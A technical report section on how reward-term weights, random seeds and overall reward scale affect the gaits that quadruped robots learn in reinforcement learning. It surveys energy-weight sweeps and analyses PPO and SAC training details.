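Weight sweeps with few seeds are even more misleading. If the weight has no effect and 80% of runs trot at both of two settings, then with three seeds per setting there is a 50% chance that every run trots at one setting and at least one run doesn't at the other.

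If the true failure rate is f, ten runs all succeed with probability (1 − f)¹⁰. That probability is 5% when f is about 0.26, so after ten successes in ten runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 26%. After five successes in five runs, it is 45%. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% at the same confidence takes 59 runs with no failures.

An experimenter can compare two reward weights with Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability that chance alone would divide the observed trots at least this unevenly between the two groups. The table shows the results for 80% trots against 50% with different numbers of seeds.

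| Seeds per weight | Trots at weight A | Trots at weight B | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 16 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 32 | 20 | 0.01 |

The weight may still have an effect even though the p-value is 0.35. If the true rates were 80% and 50%, ten seeds per weight would give p below 0.05 only about 13% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 45 seeds per weight. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recommends using this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, to choose the number of runs in advance.

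Large effects can be detected with far fewer seeds. If all five runs trot at one weight and none of the five do at the other, p is 0.008. With three seeds per weight, even a complete switch gives p = 0.10, so a three-seed sweep cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold on gait labels. Continuous measurements such as the duty factor can be used to detect smaller differences with the same number of runs, if the runs do not fall into separate clusters.

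In all of these calculations, one training run counts as one observation, because the 4,096 robots in a run share a policy.

The calculations also assume that the experimenter reports every run. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that choosing seeds can bias results, and *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* notes that several codebases include tools for finding the best seed. If only 30% of seeds produce a gait, it still has a 97% chance of appearing in a set of ten runs. A video of the best run therefore shows that a reward configuration can produce a gait, but not how often it does.

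## What happens to the gait when individual weights change?

The clearest evidence about single weights is for the weight on energy use. Several groups have removed the energy term or changed its weight several-fold, and their robots moved in visibly different ways. There is much less evidence about the 10 or 20% changes that designers make when fine-tuning.

### How much energy weight can a robot take?

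Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, ran a large sweep on ANYmal-C in the Isaac Gym simulator. They trained at 16 commanded speeds, from 0.5 to 2.0 m/s in steps of 0.1, and tried 11 energy weights between 0.5 and 4.5 at each speed, which makes 176 policies. Their reward was

R = [exp(−‖v* − v‖²/σ) + 0.5 exp(−(ω* − ω)²/0.25) + α exp(−P/800)] / Z

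where ω is the turning rate, P the mechanical power in watts (absolute values, summed over the joints), α the energy weight and Z a normaliser. The energy term is a bonus for using little power. It equals 1 when the robot uses none and 0.37 at 800 watts.

The robot stood still to save energy when the energy weight α was too large, and walked inefficiently and unnaturally when it was too small. For each speed, Liang and colleagues chose the largest α that kept the tracking error below a fixed threshold. The chosen α fell as the speed rose. A weight of 3.0 worked at 1.0 m/s, but they used 0.9 at 2.0 m/s.

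The formula explains the trend. They set σ to v*²/3, so a robot that stands still scores exp(−3) = 0.05 for speed tracking whatever the command. It also collects the full 0.5 for turning and the full α for energy. Perfect tracking adds 0.95 to the speed term but loses α(1 − exp(−P/800)) of the energy bonus. Standing still therefore scores higher once walking needs more than a certain power:

| Energy weight α | Standing still scores higher if walking needs more than |
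|---|---|
| 0.9 | no limit (walking always scores higher) |
| 1.0 | 2,400 W |
| 2.0 | 515 W |
| 3.0 | 305 W |
| 4.5 | 190 W |

Walking faster takes more power, so at higher commanded speeds a lower weight on the energy penalty is enough to make the robot stop walking. The robot can also save energy by walking more slowly than commanded, so speed tracking may suffer well before it stops.

To train one policy for all speeds, Liang and colleagues made α depend on the commanded speed, interpolating linearly between the selected values. Perfect tracking with no energy use would then earn 4.5 at 1.0 m/s (α = 3.0) but only 2.4 at 2.0 m/s (α = 0.9), and they found that such differences often made training unstable. They therefore recorded the final reward of the selected policy at each speed, interpolated between these values, and divided the reward by the result, the normaliser Z. Dividing by Z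 doesn't change the ranking of gaits at a single speed, but it changes how much each speed counts when one policy is trained for many speeds.

The resulting policy walked at 0.5 m/s and trotted at 2.0 m/s. At 1.0 m/s, one diagonal pair of legs moved together while the other pair was out of step. Because the weight changed with speed, the change in gait can't be attributed to the weight alone. Policies with a fixed α did worse. With α fixed at 0.9, the robot tracked speed about as well but used considerably more energy. At 3.0 it tracked speed less accurately, and at 0 it used orders of magnitude more energy. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from varying the weight and how much came from Z.

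The smaller Unitree Go1 needed more than an energy term. Liang and colleagues suspect that its motors are strong for its weight, so an energy penalty alone restrains it too little. They added fixed penalties for limbs hitting the ground, joints leaving their allowed range and rapid changes in joint commands, but no gait terms. They had to begin training at low speeds and widen the range gradually, even for policies meant for one speed. They tried eight energy weights from 0.7 to 2.1 at each of five speeds from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s.

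They do not say how many training seeds they used for either robot. Seed variation could easily shift the largest usable weight at any one speed by a step or more, but it is unlikely to produce a clear downward trend across 16 speeds. In the sweep they measured tracking error but not footfalls, which they plotted only for the final policy. The sweep therefore shows how large the energy weight can be before tracking gets too poor, but not where one gait changes to another.

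### One energy weight, three gaits

The gait can change a great deal with target speed even when the energy weight stays the same. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), Fu, Kumar and colleagues trained separate policies for the Unitree A1 in the RaiSim simulator at three target speeds, all with an energy weight of 0.04. The robot walked at 0.375 m/s, trotted at 0.9 m/s, and at 1.5 m/s used a gait they call a bounce, which this report calls a pronk. Contact sensors on the real robot's feet recorded the same footfall sequences.

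A fixed weight worked across these speeds because of how the rest of the reward was built. Leaving out small penalties for sideways motion and turning, each step earned

r = 20v* − 20|v − v*| − 0.04P

where the first term is a bonus for staying upright. A robot that stands still earns zero, and a robot moving at or below the target speed earns 20v − 0.04P. Moving therefore beats standing as long as it costs less than 20/0.04 = 500 joules per metre. The three policies used about 31, 41 and 91 joules per metre, assuming that their energy figures are in joules. The weight would have to rise more than fivefold before standing still beat even the pronk.

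In the reward that Liang and colleagues used, by contrast, perfect tracking adds 0.95 at every speed, while the energy penalty grows with speed. This difference is enough to explain why Liang and colleagues needed a weight that varied with speed and Fu and colleagues did not. Liang and colleagues also found training with the earlier reward unstable, and suspected that its negative values were the cause.

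The training procedure also affected the gait. When Fu and colleagues trained a single policy on all speeds with the same reward, it only walked and trotted, although trotting wasted energy at high speed. They attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation. They then trained the single policy to imitate the three specialist policies at first, and steadily reduced the weight on imitation to zero, leaving only the reward. The final policy changed gait smoothly with speed. Imitation seems to have affected the gait by giving training a better starting point.

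Without the energy term, the robot tapped its feet at high frequency at every target speed, and in one case fell off the terrain after four seconds. The energy term alone was not enough to produce stable gaits. When Fu and colleagues kept it but trained the robot on flat ground instead of slightly uneven terrain, all ten runs produced tilted, unstable gaits. They don't report how many runs produced the walk, trot and pronk on uneven terrain.

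### From bounding to trotting

Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) ran a better-replicated comparison in *LoComposition*, training the Unitree Go2 on rough terrain in Isaac Lab with 12 seeds per configuration. Their reward had only velocity tracking and a penalty on mechanical power. They enforced other limits, such as maximum torque, by ending episodes at random, with a higher probability for larger violations.

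Without the power penalty, the robot bounded and had all its feet off the ground 22 to 26% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.008 per watt, it trotted and always kept at least one foot on the ground. Its cost of transport on flat ground fell from 1.18 to 0.28.

Kordos and colleagues show contact patterns but do not report how many seeds produced each gait. Still, the narrow spread of their results makes a mix of gaits across seeds unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for the trotting configuration's cost of transport is only ±0.01. If one of the 12 runs had a cost of transport of 1.18, the interval would have been about ±0.17. Even a run at 0.43, the value for a more efficient bounding gait in another configuration, would have widened it to about ±0.03. Seed variation is therefore a poor explanation for this change of gait.

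They also tried intermediate energy weights. As the weight rose, the cost of transport fell consistently and the robot gradually became less able to handle difficult terrain, but it learned to walk at every weight. They don't say which gait it used at each of these weights, so the weight at which bounding gave way to trotting is unknown.

By a rough estimate, that point is far below 0.008. For a robot of about 15 kg moving at 1 m/s, the two costs of transport correspond to 174 watts for the bound and 41 watts for the trot, a difference of 133 watts. The reported speed errors, 0.17 and 0.19 m/s, give the bound an advantage of about 0.025 in the tracking term. The two gaits would then earn equal reward at a weight of 0.025/133, or about 0.0002. This estimate combines tracking errors on rough terrain with energy use on flat ground and ignores how well each gait copes with obstacles, so it could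 be wrong by a large factor. Even so, changing the weight by 20% from 0.008 would be unlikely to make the robot bound again.

In a later version of their paper, Liang and colleagues found a similar contrast on the Go1. Instead of making the weight depend on speed, they divided power by the robot's speed inside the energy term, which made the term depend on energy per metre. With an energy weight of 0, the robot bounced on all four feet at every speed. With a weight of 1.0, it walked at speeds up to about 0.4 m/s and moved its legs in diagonal pairs at higher speeds, with all four feet briefly leaving the ground above about 1.7 m/s. Kordos and colleagues saw trotting at every speed, and suggest this happened because they did not divide their penalty by distance.

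Liang and colleagues tested weights of 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and describe the weight as "not that sensitive". A weight of 1.0 did work for both the Go1 and ANYmal-C, but with a 50% increase to 1.5, the Go1 stopped moving when commanded to go faster than 1.9 m/s.

It is less clear that standing still was the best policy there. Ignoring the auxiliary penalties, standing would earn more reward than perfect tracking at a weight of 1.5 only if walking used more than about 1,100 joules per metre, 12 times the figure for the pronking A1. The training range also widened only when the total reward passed a threshold, so this policy may never have been trained at such speeds. The number of seeds is not stated, so the result could also come from an unlucky run.

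### Energy against falls and impacts

Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2023), in *DeepTransition*, trained a simulated quadruped to cross gaps in the ground, using a policy that adjusts a set of oscillators driving the legs. They varied the reward weights for viability (not falling), cost of transport and contact forces above 180 newtons. Each weight was high, medium (about 50% of high) or low (about 1% of high). They trained one policy in Isaac Gym for each of the 27 combinations and tested each policy in 200 attempts at a course of 12 gaps.

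More than half of the combinations failed before the first gap:

| Viability weight | Energy weight | Policies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | 9 | Eight never moved, and one walked but stopped before the gap |
| Medium or high | High | 6 | None moved |
| Medium or high | Low or medium | 12 | All moved, with varying success at the gaps |

The effect of changing a reward weight depends on its starting value. The most successful policy had a high viability weight and low energy and force weights. It crossed every gap, trotting on flat ground and pronking over the gaps. When the energy and force weights were both raised to medium, about 50 times larger, the success rate was still 99.2%. But then doubling the energy weight, from medium to high, left the robot stationary.

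Shafiee and colleagues report no repeated seeds for these combinations, so the difference between 100% and 99.2% could easily be seed variation. Seed variation is harder to accept as the reason some policies failed to move, because these included every policy with a high energy weight and nearly every policy with a low viability weight. They compare the 27 policies on success, energy and contact force, but not footfalls, so the sweep gives better evidence about failure to walk than about the choice of gait.

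### Smoothness and foot timing

Weights on smooth motion can also change the gait. Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, used a four-legged robot with a driven wheel at the end of each leg, so it can roll or step. Rolling for long periods overheated the hip motors, so the team wanted a policy that lifted the robot's feet regularly.

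They examined one penalty on uneven torque across the four legs, averaged over time, and another on the curvature of the action sequence, meaning abrupt changes in how fast the joint commands change. The second is closely related to the action-rate penalty. Using an extended version of legged_gym, they trained three seeds per condition and measured the duty factor over 60 seconds at 0.4 m/s. It was about 0.6 for the deployed policy that lifted its feet and close to 1 for the one that rolled.

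| Uneven-torque weight | Curvature weight | Result in three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.5 | Still lifted its feet |
| −0.03 | −0.1 | One rolled, two collapsed in training |
| −0.01 | −0.1 | All three rolled |

The full configuration used −0.03 and −0.5. Cutting the uneven-torque weight to a third left the type of gait unchanged, but cutting the curvature weight to a fifth changed it. The robot also kept the foot-lifting gait in a further condition, which had both weights at full strength but presented past observations to the policy differently. If every seed behaved as described, all nine runs with the heavier curvature weight lifted their feet and none of the six with the lighter weight did. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.0002 for that split, although this pools runs that differ in other settings. The evidence for a difference between the last two rows is much weaker. All three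 runs rolled in one condition, while one rolled and two collapsed in the other (p = 0.40), so seed variation could explain the difference.

Kordos and colleagues also found that the gait was sensitive to a penalty weight. They replaced their limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, action rate and body tilt with ordinary reward penalties that shared a single weight. They tried weights of 0.1, 10 and 50 with three seeds each, and only 10 produced a stable trot. With so few seeds and a fivefold gap between 10 and 50, the result doesn't show how close to 10 the weight has to be.

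*Acrobotics* (2025), a study of robot parkour, reports that removing two other smoothness penalties, on torque variation and joint acceleration, hardly affected performance on an obstacle course. It suggests that their weights were too small to matter. The torque-variation weight was a million times smaller than the action-rate weight, but comparing their effects would also require the typical values of the two terms. The experiment measured course completion, so it might have missed a change in gait.

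*Gait in Eight* (2025) likewise measured falls instead of footfalls. At the same target velocity, adding penalty terms to a velocity-tracking reward halved the number of falls during training.

The best-replicated evidence on foot air time again comes from Kordos and colleagues, who kept the power penalty and added limits on air time and on how many feet touch the ground at once. Across 12 seeds, the robot then bounded instead of trotting, with a cost of transport of 0.43 instead of 0.28. Air-time thresholds of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 seconds all failed to bring the trot back, so the choice of threshold mattered less than the presence of the limits. Violating these limits could end an episode, so a weighted air-time reward might act differently.

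*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) compares two rewards on the four-legged robot Kyon, one for air time and one for keeping each foot to a rhythm. When a leg failed, the robot switched to a three-legged gait under both rewards. With the air-time reward, its feet touched down irregularly, with brief extra contacts, while the rhythm reward produced longer, more regular steps. But only the policy trained with the rhythm reward could adjust its stepping frequency, so the reward may not be responsible for the difference.

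Terms that reward a particular foot rhythm work somewhat like imitation, because they give the robot a pattern to follow. *PGTT* (2025) reports that removing such a term reduced success on 7 cm stairs from 83.4% to 75.5% and left velocity tracking largely unaffected. In *Phase-Based Multi-Gait Learning for a Salamander-Like Robot* (2025), a related term rewarded the robot for using the full range of its gait cycle. Without it, the robot's gaits were more static and it covered less ground. The researchers ran each of 22 gaits three times on the real robot, but these trials repeated trained policies, so they don't measure variation between training seeds. Both experiments removed a term completely, so they don't show how reducing its weight would affect the gait.

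### How small were the changes?

The step between weight values varies widely from sweep to sweep. Where a paper gives only the range and the number of values, the table shows the average step.

| Sweep | Step between weights | Training seeds per setting | What was compared across weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, Go1, energy | About 17% on average | Not stated | Tracking error |
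| Liang and colleagues, ANYmal-C, energy | About 25% on average | Not stated | Tracking error |
| Liang and colleagues, later version, Go1, energy | 50% at the smallest | Not stated | Energy at all weights, footfalls at two |
| Shafiee and colleagues, three weights | Twofold at the smallest | 1 | Success, energy, contact force |
| Matsuzawa and colleagues, two weights | Threefold and fivefold | 3 | Duty factor, foot clearance |
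| Kordos and colleagues, limit penalties | Fivefold at the smallest | 3 | Whether a stable trot emerged |
| Kordos and colleagues, energy | Zero against 0.008 | 12 | Footfalls, energy |
| Fu and colleagues, energy | Zero against 0.04 | Not stated | Footfalls |

Only the first row is in the 10 to 20% range. If the eight Go1 weights were evenly spaced, five of the seven steps between them were smaller than 20%. But Liang and colleagues used these runs to find the largest weight with an acceptable tracking error, and they don't describe the gait at each weight. The cut-off doesn't imply a sudden change in behaviour, since an error that grows smoothly will also cross a fixed threshold.

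These studies therefore do not show whether a 10 or 20% change in one weight can switch the gait. They do show that removing a term can switch it, and that a fivefold change in a weight probably can. In some sweeps, the robot no longer moved when a weight was raised by 50% or doubled, but those sweeps did not repeat seeds, so the increase may not be the cause.

Some weights also seem to hardly matter over a wide range. The Go2-W kept its foot-lifting gait when the uneven-torque weight fell to a third of its value, and the gap-crossing robot succeeded almost as often when two of its weights rose fiftyfold. *Sim-to-Real* (2018), a study of a small four-legged robot called Minitaur, reports that learning was robust to a wide range of energy weights, and so it used a weight of 0.008 without tuning it. That remark is about learning in general and doesn't establish that the gait stayed the same.

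Changing a weight may have a small or large effect depending on how close the robot is to the nearest boundary between two behaviours. Under the ANYmal-C reward, standing still scores higher than walking if walking takes more than 305 watts. Raising the energy weight by 10%, from 3.0 to 3.3, lowers that threshold to 272 watts. A robot that needs 290 watts to walk at the commanded speed would then score higher by standing still, while one that needs 200 watts would score higher by walking until the weight reached about 4.3.

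## Does the overall size of the reward matter?

The sweeps above changed the balance between reward terms. A designer can also multiply the whole reward by one positive number, c, which leaves that balance alone. This cannot change which policy is best. For any policy π with return J(π):

J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c rₜ] = c J(π)

c J(π₁) ≥ c J(π₂) exactly when J(π₁) ≥ J(π₂), because c > 0

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant doesn't change how policies rank, so the points at which one gait becomes better than another stay the same. Training can still turn out differently because some numbers in the learning algorithm, such as gradient limits, don't scale with the reward.

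### What counts as a change of scale

The proof applies only when every reward is multiplied by the same factor. Sabatini and colleagues list reward weights for seven robots, and the difference between their Unitree quadrupeds and ANYmal doesn't meet this condition. The two tracking weights are 1.5 times as large on the Unitree robots (1.5 and 0.75, against 1.0 and 0.5), but the weights on action rate and joint acceleration are the same. Relative to tracking, these penalties therefore count for a third less on the Unitree robots.

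Adding a constant to every reward is different from scaling the rewards. An extra reward of 1 per second gives the same bonus to every policy that never falls, but it increases the reward lost by falling, because a fall ends the episode and stops the bonus.

Multiplying every weight by c does not always multiply the reward by c, either. Margolis and Agrawal multiply the task reward by an exponential of the penalties. In the worked example for the A1, the task reward totals 1.278 and the penalties total 0.165. With these totals, a simple version of their formula gives 1.278 × exp(−0.165) = 1.08. Doubling every weight gives 2.556 × exp(−0.33) = 1.84, 1.7 times as much. The penalties then remove 28% of the task reward instead of 15%, so the best gait could change.

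The size of the reward also matters when training compares it with a fixed number. Liang and colleagues widened the range of commanded speeds once the total reward passed a threshold. Rescaling such a reward without rescaling the threshold will change when in training the robot receives fast commands.

### Following the factor through PPO

When PPO compares an action's outcome with the critic's prediction, the result is a number called the advantage:

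δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ) δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

Here V is the critic's prediction and λ, usually 0.95, controls how far ahead the sum reaches. Once the critic has learned to predict the rescaled returns, every δ and every advantage is c times its old value. Most implementations then normalise the advantages:

Ãₜ = (Aₜ − mean of A) / (standard deviation of A)

The factor c is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The policy loss depends on Ã and the action probabilities, so c does not affect it directly. The balance between the policy loss and PPO's small entropy bonus also stays the same.

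The critic has no such protection, because it learns by minimising the squared error (R − V)², where R is the return estimated from the data and V is the critic's prediction. If the returns and predictions are c times larger, the squared error is c² times larger. The gradient is the error multiplied by the sensitivity of V to the network's parameters, so for a given network it grows in proportion to c. It can grow by a factor of up to c² if the network's weights have also grown to produce larger outputs.

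The cancellation in the policy loss is also incomplete at the start of training. A new critic outputs small random values whatever the reward scale. With c = 0.1, these values are ten times larger relative to the rewards than with c = 1, so they distort the first advantages more.

### When the critic's error shrinks the actor's gradient

Many PPO implementations limit the norm of the gradient in each update. If one limit covers both the policy network (the actor) and the critic, a large critic gradient also shrinks the actor's gradient. *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, from the documentation of the reinforcement learning library skrl, gives pseudocode that adds the policy, entropy and value losses and clips the gradient of the sum.

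The table is for an example in which the actor's gradient has norm 0.3, the critic's gradient has norm 0.4 at c = 1 and is assumed to grow in proportion to c, and the limit on their combined norm is 1. Switching off the multiplication by dt = 0.02 in a 50 Hz controller gives c = 50.

| | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared value error, relative to c = 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Critic gradient norm | 0.04 | 0.4 | 20 |
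| Actor gradient norm before clipping | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Joint norm | 0.30 | 0.50 | 20.0 |
| Actor gradient norm after clipping | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.015 |

At c = 50, clipping makes the actor's gradient 20 times smaller. Stable-Baselines3, another widely used library, has different defaults. Its *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* halves the weight of the value loss and sets the clipping limit to 0.5, but the actor's gradient in this example is still 0.015 at c = 50.

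With plain gradient descent, the actor would then learn 20 times more slowly. But most of these libraries use the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's average gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. If clipping shrinks every actor gradient by the same factor, both quantities shrink equally and the step stays the same. Adam also adds a constant to the divisor, usually 10⁻⁸, but this is too small to matter here. The actor that Sabatini and colleagues trained with PPO for quadrupeds has about 287,000 parameters, so a gradient of norm 0.015 has a typical entry of 0.00003, which is far larger than the constant.

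Clipping does affect the actor's steps when the clipping factor changes during training. Suppose the robots reach harder terrain and the critic's gradient suddenly grows tenfold. At c = 1, it might rise from 0.04 to 0.4, and the joint norm would stay below the limit. At c = 50, it would rise from 2 to 20, and the clipped actor gradient would fall from 0.15 to 0.015. Adam's running measure of gradient size would still reflect the older, larger gradients, so the actor's steps would shrink to about a tenth. With Adam's usual memory setting of 0.999, they would need about 3,500 updates to recover to half their former size, or 175 iterations at 20 updates per iteration.

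### What rsl_rl does

Most legged_gym results come from policies trained with the rsl_rl library. According to *RSL-RL* (Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues, 2025), Rudin and Hoeller developed the library's first version for the work that introduced legged_gym. RSL-RL's *Configuration* lists the current defaults as the Adam optimiser, a gradient limit of 1.0, a value-loss weight of 1.0, and advantages normalised across all the data of an iteration.

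Whether the actor and critic share the gradient limit may depend on the version of RSL-RL. *Genesis backflip*, a project that trains the Unitree Go2, includes a modified copy of rsl_rl 1.0.2 that keeps both networks in one module under a single Adam optimiser. A joint limit is standard for that arrangement, according to *Global Gradient Clipping*, a page in the documentation of rl4burn, a smaller PPO library. The current version of RSL-RL takes the actor and critic as separate models but still has a single setting for the limit, according to its *Algorithms* page. The documentation does not specify whether the limit applies to both models together or to each one, so an experimenter needs to check the source code of the installed version. In ProtoMotions, an NVIDIA library for simulated characters, each network has its own optimiser.

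rsl_rl's adaptive learning rate offsets some of the effect. The library measures how much each update changes the policy and adjusts the learning rate to keep that change near a target. If clipping makes the actor's steps too small, the learning rate rises. If both networks share an optimiser, the critic's steps grow as well.

Another rsl_rl default, which is harder to offset, limits how far the critic's predictions should move in one iteration to 0.2 in the units of the return. Once a prediction has moved more than 0.2 towards its target, its loss no longer pushes it further. The source code of Ray, a library for distributed machine learning, warns that this kind of limit is "sensitive to the scale of the rewards" and advises a larger value when predicted returns are large.

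The worked example for the A1 shows how sensitive. Its reward of 0.022 per step gives a discounted return of about 2.2.

| | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical return | 0.22 | 2.2 | 111 |
| Limit of 0.2 as a share of that return | 90% | 9% | 0.18% |
| Iterations to reach it from zero, in steps of 0.2 | 2 | 12 | 557 |

Rudin and colleagues trained for 1,500 iterations, so at c = 50 the critic could spend a third of such a run reaching the right magnitude. The true delay would probably be shorter, because Adam's momentum and the parameters that all states share can move predictions past the limit. But Adam's steps do not grow with the size of the error, so a critic whose predictions must move 50 times as far takes longer even without the limit.

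A critic that learns slowly biases some actions' advantages more than others. Normalisation subtracts the mean advantage, which removes any error that is the same in all states. But if the critic also misjudges which states are better than others, part of that error stays in the advantages, and PPO reinforces or discourages actions partly because of the state the robot was already in.

A small c has the opposite effect. Adam's steps move the predictions by similar absolute amounts at any reward scale, so with c = 0.1 the fluctuations in the predictions are ten times larger relative to the returns than with c = 1. Scaling the reward either up or down can therefore cause problems.

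### Why scale changes exploration in SAC

SAC adds an entropy bonus to the reward at every step, and its temperature α sets the size of that bonus. With rescaled rewards, the objective becomes

Σ (c r + α H) = c Σ (r + (α/c) H),

where H is the entropy. Multiplying the reward by c at a fixed temperature therefore has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the temperature by c.

Take a simplified robot that can choose between two first steps, whose long-term values differ by 0.02. SAC's optimal policy chooses each with a probability proportional to exp(value/α). At α = 0.02:

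| Reward scale | Probability of the better step |
|---|---|
| c = 0.1 | 52% |
| c = 1 | 73% |
| c = 50 | above 99.99% |

The robot acts almost at random with c = 0.1 and almost always takes the step that looks better with c = 50, which is risky early in training, when the critic's estimates are poor. When Haarnoja and colleagues introduced SAC in 2018, they reported that small rewards gave nearly uniform policies that failed to exploit the reward, while large rewards made policies nearly deterministic and left them in poor local optima. A version of SAC from later that year tunes the temperature automatically.

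Automatic tuning replaces the fixed temperature with a target entropy. When the policy is less random than the target, α rises, and when it is more random, α falls. If the reward is c times larger, the temperature should settle at c times its old value:

Σ (c r + c α H) = c Σ (r + α H)

Automatic tuning restores the original trade-off, and the target entropy then sets the amount of exploration. Sabatini and colleagues used automatic tuning and chose a larger target-entropy setting for the humanoids G1 and H1 (0.5) than for the other robots (0.167).

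The temperature takes time to adjust, though. Sabatini and colleagues started it at 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and 200 updates in each of 800 iterations. If the updates use Adam on the logarithm of the temperature, each can change that logarithm by about 0.00002. Over 160,000 updates, the logarithm can change by at most about 3.2, which changes the temperature by a factor of 25. If 0.001 suited the original reward, switching off timestep scaling would require a 50-fold rise, which the run is too short to allow. A designer who did so would also need to raise the starting temperature or its learning rate.

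### Clipping negative rewards to zero

Setting negative total rewards to zero, as MushroomRL's code does, helps early in training, when penalties often outweigh the tracking reward. Otherwise, a robot that loses reward at every step can improve its return by falling over and ending the episode. Clipping removes this incentive because staying upright for another step can't lower the return.

This operation works well with a change of overall scale. For any positive c,

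max(0, c r) = c max(0, r),

so it makes no difference whether the code rescales before or after clipping. LeggedGym-Ex multiplies every weight by dt when training starts and clips the sum later, and it would get the same result in the opposite order.

Clipping does not work this way when only the penalties grow. In the worked example, tracking adds 1.278, the ordinary penalties subtract 0.165, and a landing after short swings subtracts another 0.4. Now multiply all the penalties, including the one for the landing, by k:

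| Penalty factor k | Step without a landing | Landing step before clipping | Landing step after clipping | Cost of the landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.113 | 0.713 | 0.713 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.453 | −1.547 | 0 | 0.453 |
| 10 | 0 (−0.372 before clipping) | −4.372 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the air-time weight by five increases the reward lost at this landing by only 13%, because clipping removes the rest of the penalty. At k = 10, the robot loses no reward by landing, because the timesteps before and after already score zero. Repeatedly raising a penalty to suppress short steps may therefore weaken the incentive to take longer ones.

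Clipping can also change which gait scores best when penalties arrive unevenly. Two gaits that track equally well and have the same average penalty earn the same average reward without clipping, but clipping can favor the one that concentrates its penalties in a few timesteps, because it loses at most the positive reward available in those timesteps. A gait that lands all four feet at once could therefore have an advantage over one that spreads its landings over the stride. This follows from the formula, but only a comparison of trained gaits would show how often it matters.

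### What experiments on reward scale found

Henderson and colleagues tested reward scale by multiplying the rewards for DDPG, an algorithm that learns from a critic without normalising advantages. The scale had a large effect on returns, but the effect was inconsistent across tasks and scaling values. In one example, DDPG failed to learn the HalfCheetah task at very small scales. The effect also changed when they added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. This suggests that the effect comes from the neural networks and their training, as expected, since scaling the rewards doesn't change the optimal policy.

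In 2020, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, examined details in PPO's code that the algorithm's description largely left out. One was dividing each reward by a running standard deviation of the discounted return. Switching this on or off strongly affected returns on simulated walking tasks, as did how the networks were initialised and whether the learning rate was gradually reduced. Such details accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO.

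*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues) compares more than 250,000 policies trained on five simulated tasks. Normalising the critic's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but clearly hurt performance on Walker2d. Limiting how far the critic's predictions can move, which rsl_rl does by default, reduced returns. Normalising advantages within each batch made little difference. The tasks are simpler than a modern legged-robot task and the runs used far fewer parallel simulations, so these results justify testing rsl_rl's defaults but not yet changing them.

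Schwarke and colleagues say that rsl_rl follows several recommendations from *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, a 2022 guide by Huang and colleagues, including the correct treatment of episodes that run out of time. rsl_rl can normalise observations and an optional curiosity reward, but its documentation lists no option to normalise the task reward or the critic's targets. Unless the designer adds such normalisation, nothing reduces the effect of c on the critic.

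### Reward and value normalisation

Reward normalisation divides the reward by a running estimate of the size of the return. Multiplying every reward by c also multiplies the estimate by c, so c cancels once the estimate has settled. The method normally doesn't subtract the mean, because that would add a constant to every reward and so change how much the robot loses by falling. Early in training, when most robots fall, the estimate can be very different from its later value, so the effective reward scale can drift during the run even though the weights never change.

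Value normalisation leaves the reward alone and trains the critic to predict

(R − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the returns. Subtracting μ is harmless here, because the code adds it back before it computes advantages. When μ and σ change, the critic's existing outputs suddenly stand for different returns. Pop-Art, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016, adjusts the critic's last layer at the same moment so that its predictions stay the same.

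Some newer methods only partly remove the reward's scale. DreamerV3, a 2023 algorithm by Hafner and colleagues that learns inside a model of its environment, divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but never by less than 1. This shrinks large returns without magnifying small ones, which might be mostly noise. Return ranges of 111 and 2.2 would both become 1, but a range of 0.22 would stay at 0.22.

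Other methods make the scale matter more. Sabatini and colleagues note that recent fast versions of SAC for humanoids use distributional critics, which predict a probability for each of many possible returns. The designer usually fixes the lowest and highest possible return in advance. If the range is −10 to 10, a typical return of 2.2 fits within it. At c = 50, the returns near 111 would all fall into the highest category, and the critic could no longer distinguish good states from better ones.

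None of these methods corrects the balance between reward terms. A torque penalty that is ten times too heavy relative to the tracking reward stays that way after normalisation.

### Does scale change the gait?

These experiments all measured returns, and none recorded footfalls while changing the reward scale. There seems to be no published test of whether the same reward at c = 0.1, 1 and 50 gives the same distribution of gaits across seeds.

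Reward scale could still affect the gait through early training. At c = 50, the critic's delay would fall in the period when a robot first moves from shuffling to stepping. The robot could then settle in a different local optimum, or it might reach the same trot a few hundred iterations later. Reaching the same trot seems more likely for PPO far from a boundary between gaits, because many parts of the algorithm cancel c. For SAC with a fixed temperature, a 50-fold change in scale alters the objective, so a change of gait would be less surprising.

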